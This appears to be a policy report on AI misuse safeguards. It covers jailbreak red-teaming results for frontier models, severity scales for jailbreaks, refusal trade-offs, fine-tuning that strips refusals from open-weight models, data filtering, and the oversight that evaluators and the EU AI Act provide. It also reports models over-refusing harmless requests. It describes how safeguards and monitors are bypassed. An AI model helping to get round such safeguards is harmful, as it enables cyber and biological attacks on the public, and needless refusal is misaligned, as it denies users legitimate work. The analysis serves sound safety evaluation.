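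OpenAI gave AISI help that a criminal would not have: the exact wording of the safety policy, the monitoring model's reasoning and immediate feedback from the classifiers. Four private red teams had similar access for more than a month, and OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. An outsider would probably need more time than AISI did, but could keep trying for as long as the model was available.

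For Astra, OpenAI first retried old jailbreaks and variations on them, but none produced a working exploit on ExploitBench. New automated searches found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI says one part of this work took about 200,000 GPU hours. That figure is not comparable with the 700,000 for GPT-5.6, because it excludes computing used by the attacking models and because OpenAI says its search methods had become more efficient.

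Four private red teams also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is encouraging, but a jailbreak had to achieve more to meet those criteria than it did for GPT-5.6. For GPT-5.6, testers first looked for attacks that produced prohibited answers on several examples, and OpenAI then tried the promising ones on longer tasks. For Astra, even the initial cyber screening used part of ExploitBench. A technique that produced some prohibited advice but no working exploit might have counted as a finding in June but not in September.

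OpenAI's account of red-teaming for Astra also includes no attempt by AISI to break the model's misuse safeguards. AISI had been the most successful outside tester of GPT-5.6, so its absence makes the clean result less convincing.

### How long does a bypass take?

AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so the time and cost of a bypass are more informative than whether one exists. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, reports how long AISI took to bypass the safeguards on two models released this spring. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

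| Model | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Universal jailbreak in six hours |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | AISI | Jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, extended to longer agent tasks within days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | Broken for under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI | Broken for under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI | Held |

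AISI and FAR.AI reached different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, most likely because AISI had privileged access and some of the world's most experienced jailbreakers. FAR.AI's result suggests that Sol was much harder to misuse than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or xAI's Grok 4.5, while AISI's suggests that a sufficiently capable team could still misuse it.

The results for Fable 5 also seem to conflict with Anthropic's account. Anthropic wrote in June that government, private and internal teams had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In its launch post, it credited AISI only with progress towards one. The difference may be one of definition, since a jailbreak can work on long tasks but on too narrow a range of them to count as universal. A reader who saw only "no universal jailbreak" would not learn how far experts had got within days.

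The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic repaired the gap Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's post doesn't include the number of attempts or the time CAISI spent, so this finding is hard to compare with AISI's results.

Safeguards have improved over time. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. AISI, whose red team Davies leads, similarly reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, so Davies credited the gains to developers' work on safeguards.

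Attack methods had improved by the time GPT-5.5's safeguards were bypassed in six hours in April 2026, so that result doesn't show that progress on safeguards had stopped. CNAS describes a January test in which 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences. The next month AISI published a stronger automated attack, which CNAS believes made jailbreaks easier to find again. The time to a bypass depends on both the safeguards and the attacks, so developers need to retest old safeguards as attack methods improve.

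Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, includes Google's newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker measures how often a single attempt, either one prompt or a longer conversation, gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, attempts succeeded 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once with the Google model and 13% with OpenAI's. Persistence probably helps a skilled attacker more than these figures indicate, because a skilled attacker learns from failed attempts.

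### The cost to harmless users

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any jailbreak test, so Oathout and colleagues argue that testers should also count refusals of legitimate work as failures. GPT-6 Luna resisted more cyber jailbreaks than the more capable GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

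SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured both kinds of error in OpenAI's models with their safeguards on.

| Model | Requests to be refused that it refused | Harmless requests that it allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra refused a quarter more of the requests it was supposed to refuse, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how common each kind of request is. If there were 1,000 harmless requests like those in the test for every harmful one, Astra would refuse about 220 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. That could easily be justified if the harmful request was for help with a biological weapon, and excessive if it was for help with a minor cyber offence.

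Repairs can make safeguards interfere with more legitimate work. Anthropic's fix for the Amazon technique flagged more ordinary coding. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate work more often than it wanted, including long-running tasks and work that did not seem directly related to security. A developer that reports a repaired jailbreak should therefore also report how many more harmless requests the repair blocks.

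### What to test in a variant

Jailbreak tests are designed for models that are supposed to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to complete advanced security requests, and it completes 95.0% of them, so a low refusal rate would show only that the training had worked. Testers need to test the protections meant to prevent misuse when the model rarely refuses.

Testers could start with access controls, checking whether someone with false documents can get approved, whether stolen credentials work from an unfamiliar computer, and whether a vendor's customers can reach the model without approval. In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI lists stolen accounts and work outside an approved scope as risks even among trusted users, and a jailbreak contest for the public model doesn't test for either risk.

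Detecting misuse is harder because approved users routinely do work that looks suspicious. A good test would give trusted red-teamers approved accounts and have them mix authorised jobs with attacks on a decoy company that had not agreed to them. Testers could measure what share of the attacks the monitors caught, how long detection took, and how many authorised jobs the monitors interrupted. Astra took over a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours, so a review the next day could come too late.

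Testers need to try to get help with activities that are off limits even to approved users. Anthropic divides cyber requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual use, such as exploit development. An attacker who gets slightly past them may get only low-risk help.

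A classifier for approved penetration testers has less room for error than one for the public model, because it must allow exploit development but block ransomware, even though an attacker may need both and the code can look similar. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits for Fable, such as evading security software. The remaining limits on a permissive tier could therefore be easier to get around than the limits on the public model, even with equally good classifiers.

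Developers have published some of this evidence. OpenAI has reported completion rates for its cyber variants and measured how often two of them attacked systems outside their assignment. It also tested Astra under the Daybreak Blue tier. Astra completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities, but very few of the more advanced requests that the tier is not meant to cover. This is a good test of whether the tier allows the right work when users ask without a jailbreak, but it doesn't show whether an approved user with a jailbreak could get the model to complete the advanced requests too.

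Much less is public about the protections that matter most for the permissive variants. OpenAI reported 80.6% recall for its cyber monitors, but it measured this in a test of its public models' safeguards, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the monitors would work on professional testers' accounts. Results from red-teamers posing as dishonest approved customers would be more useful than another jailbreak score, but they are hard to find for either company's variants.

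### Rating a jailbreak

The dispute over Amazon's findings in June showed that a developer and a government could look at the same jailbreak and disagree about whether it was an emergency. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
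- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

The sum of these scores determines the level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers cannot lower the level, but they can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond what existing tools offer, the level is zero regardless of the other scores.

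Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. By this logic, the Amazon technique would also score at or near zero, because weaker models could do the same work.

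This rule is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it lowers a jailbreak's severity rating whenever another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, even though the developer has fixed nothing. The rating measures added risk at one moment, not how good the safeguards are.

In June, CNAS proposed its own criteria for assessing jailbreaks. Two of them, how widely a jailbreak works and how dangerous the results are, closely match Anthropic's. Another is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task. This would be a useful addition to Anthropic's criteria, because AISI needed only hours to jailbreak Fable 5 for single exchanges but days for longer work, and serious attacks mostly depend on longer work.

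The effort has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. OpenAI said in September that it was working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed one modelled on the scores that security teams use for software flaws. The proposed system considers the capability gained, the scope of the jailbreak and how easy it is to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

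Outside testers have a particular interest in agreed severity ratings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes developers that listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines for fixes and do not promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies. With a common scale, a developer would at least have to explain which score it disagreed with.

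These scales fit general-purpose models better than permissive variants. Anthropic's scale would not cover the theft of an approved GPT-5.6-Cyber account, because the theft is not a jailbreak. Yet it would score highly on three of the scale's four questions, since the thief would gain expert help with many offensive tasks and need little skill to use it. A rating system for variants would have to cover failures of vetting, account security and monitoring as well as jailbreaks.

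## What if the variant is open-weight or built by someone else?

OpenAI and Anthropic can vet customers, monitor accounts and fix a faulty classifier because customers use their models over the internet and never receive a copy. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it, so its developer does not decide whether a specialised variant will exist, how much the variant will refuse or who will use it.

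### What the download leaves behind

Classifiers and the systems that review accounts and monitor long tasks are separate programs, so they stay with the developer when someone downloads the weights. A developer can publish a classifier alongside its model, but a user who wants help with an attack will not run it. The developer also has no account to ban. If testers find a serious weakness, the developer can release a corrected version, but the old copies will keep working.

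Refusal training does come with the download, because it is part of the weights. But anyone who can train the model further can also train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, cite research on this going back to *Shadow Alignment*, a 2023 paper by Xianjun Yang and colleagues. They write that ordinary fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model. It can also happen by accident, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues warned in the title of another early paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

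Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss, an open-weight model the company released in August 2025. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. Most people who want such a model would not need to do the training themselves, because others have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. One skilled person can permanently remove an open model's refusals for everyone else, whereas a developer can block a jailbreak of its closed model after learning of it.

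### Judging the worst variant

Developers of earlier open models estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this a flaw, since determined attackers will not use the released version. They argued that a developer should judge the most dangerous variant that someone else could realistically make. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise calls for tests of "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

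The team assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make two specialised versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They trained one on biology tasks with a web browser and the other on 264 hacking-contest challenges.

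They compared the biology specialist with three leading open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared both specialists with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both fields.

| | Biology specialist | Cyber specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the training | Large gains on several tests | A slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three | Equal or worse on every test |
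| Compared with other open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not tested |

The biology-specialised model improved partly because it stopped refusing requests, but it was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model.

The cyber specialist gained little, partly because gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests. None of the models, including o3, could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, which have little to do with security.

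OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither specialised variant reached the High capability level. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The team acknowledged that these results were limited because their training data included no real zero-day vulnerabilities and the models had only simple tools. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed.

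Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with comparing a new model with existing open ones, which is that small increases in capability add up. If each new open model were 3% more capable than the best one before it, every developer could say that its own release added very little, yet after 24 releases the best open model would be twice as capable as at the start. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well as a comparison. The High threshold could provide one, but only if a developer is prepared to withhold a model that crosses it.

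### Does the conclusion hold for newer open models?

OpenAI's finding applies to gpt-oss and to the training methods of mid-2025. People who have the weights can keep trying better methods, so the finding could go out of date even for gpt-oss. More importantly, gpt-oss is no longer among the strongest open models.

Cisco's *Antares* (2026), a report on a family of small security models, gives some idea of the change. In each of 500 tasks, Cisco gave the model a description of a type of weakness and asked it to find the vulnerable files in a real software project. The score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of vulnerable files the model found with the share of its answers that were right.

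| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | Closed, general-purpose | 0.229 |
| Antares-3B | Cisco specialist | 0.223 |
| Antares-1B | Open-weight specialist | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight, general-purpose | 0.186 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight, general-purpose | 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | Closed, general-purpose | 0.048 |

GLM-5.2's score was 2.7 times that of gpt-oss-120b and about 80% that of GPT-5.5. The test is only a rough guide to a model's ability to attack systems, because finding a vulnerable file is much easier than exploiting it. It also allowed just 15 commands per task, which seems to have suited some models better than others. GPT-5 scored half as much as the smaller GPT-5 Mini, though it is unlikely to be half as good at security work.

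The specialised models' results are a reason to be careful with OpenAI's finding that cyber training added little to gpt-oss. Cisco built Antares on small general-purpose models that scored almost zero on this test. After specialised training, the version with 3 billion parameters nearly matched GPT-5.5 and beat GLM-5.2, which is about 250 times its size. gpt-oss gained less partly because it had already had extensive training in using tools. Cisco also trained Antares for the kind of task in the test, and GPT-5.5 did better on the largest projects. Still, a developer that fine-tunes its model only on hacking contests could miss a narrower skill that someone else can add.

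Such a specialised model can also be very cheap to use. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco releases Antares, open-weight small models for locating code vulnerabilities* (2026) gives Cisco's estimate that running the whole test cost less than $1 with Antares and about $141 with GPT-5.5.

Wallace and colleagues themselves expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. OpenAI first applied its protections for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model in March 2026, with GPT-5.4. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) warns that open models may keep making frontier models' dual-use capabilities more accessible a few months after the frontier models are released. On that timetable, the best open models of late 2026 may well have reached High already, at least after hostile fine-tuning, and the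 2025 result is not a good reason to think otherwise.

OpenAI's method remains more useful than its conclusion, because any developer can repeat it on a newer model. If the result is worrying, the developer cannot rely on adding a classifier. It must withhold the weights, make the model harder to retrain, or keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

### A security model that anyone can download

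In January 2026, Cisco also released Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a specialised security model that answers questions in conversation and is meant for work such as sorting security alerts, summarising incidents and planning simulated attacks. Cisco built it on the base version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones, so Cisco had no refusals to remove. It trained the model on 8 billion tokens of security text, then on about two million examples, some of them about safety, and finally used reinforcement learning.

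In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that the model had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-tuning. They tested it on HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts that seek harmful material, from hate speech to malware.

| Setup | Prompts refused or handled safely | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.75% | 149 |
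| Foundation-Sec alone | 54.25% | 183 |
| Foundation-Sec with a system prompt | 93.00% | 28 |
| Foundation-Sec with a system prompt and Llama Guard | 98.25% | 7 |

A system prompt is written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and Llama Guard is a separate classifier that checks both requests and answers. Together they cut the number of harmful answers from 183 to 7. But anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove both, which takes no training and very little skill. The protection therefore does almost nothing against a criminal who downloads the model, though it works well for a company that wants to keep its own employees or customers from misusing it.

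The model's download page, Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning*, lists the 93% score beside the model's name without mentioning the system prompt or the 54.25%. It does warn that safe behaviour "out-of-the-box" is not guaranteed, and it recommends Llama Guard and human oversight. The page also rules out using the model to write malware, create phishing messages or plan attacks on specific organisations, but acknowledges that the model cannot verify who its users are or what they intend.

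These light safeguards are defensible because the model does not seem very dangerous. In most of Cisco's security tests, it answers multiple-choice questions or classifies known flaws. It matched flaws to the right type of weakness 75.3% of the time, slightly better than GPT-5's 72.8%. That is useful to an analyst but is not evidence that the model can break into systems. On a test that required several steps of reasoning about attacks, it scored 41.1% and GPT-5 scored 64.3%. The case for publishing Foundation-Sec therefore depends on its limited capability, and would not apply to an open model that wrote exploits as well as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

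### Models with no conversation to refuse

Some biological models can't use refusals. Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, learned from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. A user enters a stretch of genetic letters, and the model predicts the letters that come next. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes 304 such runs, using DNA from plasmids (small loops of DNA found mainly in bacteria) and from viruses that infect bacteria.

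A chat model can refuse a request because the user states it in words and often gives a reason. A genome model receives only a sequence, and a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might enter the same one. A developer that hosts the model can screen what users enter, but it cannot do so once they have downloaded the weights and run the model themselves.

Developers therefore try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model by leaving some data out of its training. For Evo 2, they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. A model not trained on these genomes should be worse at predicting or generating their sequences.

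Someone else can still train the model on the missing data later. How much protection remains depends on how much extra training that takes, and the evidence from language models is fairly encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered information relevant to biological weapons out of language models' training data. The resulting models appeared to withstand more hostile fine-tuning than any earlier study of this kind had used. According to the 2026 study of protein models, strict filtering is the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, and undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after the main training.

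That is still not much computing for a determined organisation. The protein study cites work on language models in which undoing the filtering took up to 10,000 training steps, or 305 million tokens. Cisco used about 26 times as many tokens in the first stage of making Foundation-Sec. The comparison is rough because the models and purposes differ, but it suggests that a company able to build a specialised model would also have enough computing to undo this kind of filtering.

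Sequence models may be even easier to retrain. The protein study uses another team's figures to estimate that a single hostile fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing. One run might not restore everything that filtering removed, and the estimate assumes that a suitable dataset is readily available, which it may not be. If computing is this cheap, most of the protection comes from the difficulty of getting the data and the expertise to use it.

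Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology data in several of the datasets it used to train gpt-oss, in addition to filtering out especially hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, and saw no substantial effect on its biology scores. This may be because the same fact can appear in many documents. If a fact appears in ten documents and the developer removes half of all documents at random, the chance that all ten disappear is about 0.1%. Removing 99% of the relevant documents raises that chance to about 90%.

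This approach would probably work less well for cybersecurity, because much of what a model needs to attack software is ordinary programming knowledge that its developer wants it to have. The gpt-oss tests also suggest this, since the model's main limitation was a general weakness at long tasks, which developers are working hard to fix.

### Life-science variants of chat models

A developer that restricts access to a life-science variant of a chat model does nearly the opposite. Under Anthropic's biology access plan, for example, the knowledge stays in the model, and the company decides who may use it.

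Excluding data from training makes the model less useful to everyone, including virologists doing legitimate work. An important advantage is that it keeps the missing knowledge from anyone who steals the weights, which restricting a chat model does not. A developer could publish a filtered model and host an unfiltered version for approved laboratories, but it would then have to protect the unfiltered weights.

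The two kinds of model also help different people. A chat model can explain a procedure to a beginner and suggest why an experiment failed, which is the kind of help OpenAI's threat model for biology mainly covers. A sequence model produces strings of letters or numerical predictions that are of little use to someone without laboratory skills. Evidence that a chat model's safeguards stop beginners from making a weapon is therefore weak evidence about what an expert could do with a sequence model.

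### Does restricting closed variants still help?

If attackers can get similar help from an open model, restricting closed cyber variants may achieve little. Uren (2026) argued in June that freely available models had already caught up, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

Recent attacks give this argument some support. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on November 24 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a sharp increase in such attacks since September. Attackers were using software, originally designed for authorised security testing, that lets a model carry out an attack over many steps. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models without permission. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to attack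 the European Commission in October.

In an earlier assessment of the cyber threat up to 2027, the NCSC predicted that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations, and that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

Vetting and account security can hinder the resellers, but they have no effect on an attacker who uses an open model. Martin's report does not show how many attackers took each route, so it is hard to tell how far stricter controls on closed models would have reduced the attacks.

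But these attacks did not require a model as capable as the restricted variants. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Standard security practices could have prevented nearly all of them, and the tools were noisy enough to detect easily, although the NCSC warned that this might change.

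The attacks since September therefore show that criminals can do a lot of damage with open models, but they don't show that those models match the best closed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, so an open model would have to be better than Sol at this kind of work to succeed there, as Astra did. Uren's claim may have been nearly true for ordinary targets in June, but it is now too strong for well-defended ones, which matter most under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

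Restricting a closed variant mainly gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have a comparable open model. Suppose that open models take six months to catch up. If vetted defenders fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month, they will have fixed about 47% of them by then. If they fix only 2% a month, they will have fixed about 11%, and most of the flaws will remain when attackers get the open model. These rates are invented, but they show why a restriction helps much more when maintainers can keep up with the flaws defenders report.

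Developers should also review their restrictions as open models improve. A small security firm that cannot get approval for a closed variant can use an open model instead, but so can a criminal. Once a skill is freely available in an open model, withholding that skill from unapproved users of a closed one does little to stop attackers and still inconveniences defenders.

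## Who can check a developer's judgement?

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT users and published a system card for it the same day. OpenAI noted in the card that Codex was still running the July version, so that readers could tell which version each result described. Four days later, it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which changed what the model would do much more than the Sol update had, and promised to publish a system card later.

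It is unclear whether OpenAI has published that card. In November, its *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent documents, including the card for GPT-6 Cyber but not the one for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The list seems to go back only to October, so OpenAI could have published the card in August or September. Meanwhile, Riley (2026) reported on November 5, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, that OpenAI was extending access to GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer.

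### What OpenAI claimed for each model

In the July card for the general-purpose models, OpenAI wrote that it had adapted safeguards to each model "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The launch post for GPT-5.6-Cyber contains no equivalent sentence. In that post, OpenAI wrote that models with reduced safeguards "carry risks beyond standard model usage, whether from misuse or misalignment", and that it was releasing this model despite them because defenders needed it.

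The second statement weighs benefits against risks but does not claim that the remaining risk is small. OpenAI's framework requires the company to make a finding about safeguards before releasing a High model, so it presumably made one for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the post doesn't give the finding or the reasons for it.

Some of the protections in the post were also not yet in place. OpenAI would require hardware security keys for individual accounts from September 1, three weeks after the launch, and planned to introduce better monitoring "in the coming weeks". Other protections depended on customers. OpenAI strongly encouraged them to use a mode in which an automated reviewer checks risky actions before the model takes them, and advised them to keep the model away from production systems and the open internet. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI would have considered the safeguards sufficient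 without the later measures, or how many customers follow the advice.

The post's claims about benefits are also hard to check. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* pointed out that one repaired Chrome flaw had a public record, while hundreds of flaws in an operating system's kernel were in a disclosure process that outsiders could not see. There are good reasons to keep unfixed flaws secret, but this secrecy means the public can verify only a small part of the benefit that OpenAI weighed against the risk.

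OpenAI did better with its next variants. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a specialised life-science model and has separate sections on eight biological tests, trust-based access and the remaining safeguards, so readers can find all three in one place. GPT-6 Cyber's card was published alongside the model and includes the work of an outside tester, Irregular. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks, whereas Irregular found it clearly stronger only on long, multi-step tasks. Without Irregular's findings, readers would probably have overestimated how much the specialised training added.

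### What evaluators may see and publish

Irregular evaluated the models' capabilities. To check a judgement about safeguards, an evaluator also needs to see how the developer reached it. In autumn 2026, both companies gave some outsiders more of this kind of access.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

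OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators may not always be able to check specialised variants and trusted tiers. At Anthropic, they will almost certainly examine the specialised model, because Mythos and Fable have the same weights. Employee-like access should also let them study how Mythos customers are vetted, but having that access doesn't mean they have been asked to audit customer accounts. At OpenAI, what evaluators can check depends on the scope agreed with each organisation, which might cover how Astra behaves during training but not who uses GPT-6 Cyber.

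The choice of assessors suggests that misuse by approved customers may not be the priority. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive their developers or scheme against them, and Goodfire for studying models' internal workings. Both kinds of work are more useful for judging whether a cyber model will stay within its authorised targets than for finding a dishonest employee at an approved security firm.

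Delays matter more for variants than for most models. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6-Cyber as its leading cyber model after 87 days. If an assessor needed six weeks and OpenAI then asked for another six before publication, the report would come out at about the same time as the next variant.

The comparison with bank examiners is also limited. An examiner's authority comes from the law and a bank cannot withdraw it, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. If METR concluded the safeguards were insufficient, it could publish that conclusion but not stop a release.

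### Government testers

Government institutes have more technical resources than most outside evaluators. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the UK AI Security Institute's suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, which it uses alongside simulations of complete attacks. The institute could run both on a variant if the developer supplied it, along with its tests for jailbreaks and scope violations.

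But the institute tests closed models through cooperation with developers, as its US counterpart CAISI does. It has often published jailbreaks and capability scores. It would need a different kind of access to review application files, account bans or the activity of approved customers, and some of that information belongs to the customers.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, has legal powers that the UK institute lacks. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including through access to its source code. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can therefore reject a developer's judgement that its safeguards are sufficient, provided the Act covers the variant.

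### When a modified model gets new duties in the EU

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

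The duties that apply after a model is retrained depend mainly on who retrained it. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI makes a cyber variant of GPT-5.6, its existing duties for GPT-5.6 therefore also cover the variant, which does not count as a new model with its own set of duties.

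When another company modifies the model, the Commission normally considers it to have a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Those duties are limited to the modification. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original used, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, has more detailed rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Under its safety chapter, a developer must update its report to the AI Office when something materially undermines its earlier reasons for accepting a risk. The chapter gives further training as an example. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the result.

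The Code also lets a developer do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. For example, it need not bring in independent evaluators. To use this exemption, the developer must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
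- It knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour, access or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

Developers already make less formal comparisons of this kind. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computing power for each answer. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing power could matter.

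GPT-5.6-Cyber would have trouble meeting the conditions with Sol as the reference model, because it scored higher on ExploitGym and no longer refuses most advanced requests. The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber is a closer case, because OpenAI did not expect it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. But refusing fewer requests is a difference in safeguards, so OpenAI would have had to show that vetting and monitoring kept the risk from rising, which is what a good assessment of a variant should test.

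### Would a test of computing power catch it?

Suppose that a company retrains a large model to stop refusing cyber requests, and that the original took 10²⁶ operations to train. (OpenAI does not publish the figure for GPT-5.6.) The model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, and the company retrains it on 100 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is:

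6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about one-millionth of the original training compute. The EU guideline threshold for outside modifiers would be a third of 10²⁶, or about 3.3 × 10²⁵, which is nearly 280,000 times the compute used for the modification. Reinforcement learning usually takes more compute than simple fine-tuning, but even a thousandfold increase would leave the modification far below the threshold.

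The same is true of a real model, Cisco's Foundation-Sec. In the first stage of training, Cisco used fewer than 10 billion tokens of security text, whereas Meta had trained the original Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. If each token took the same amount of computing, that stage used less than 0.1% as much as the original training, which is hundreds of times too little to meet the guideline. A company could remove the refusals from a much stronger open model with just as little computing.

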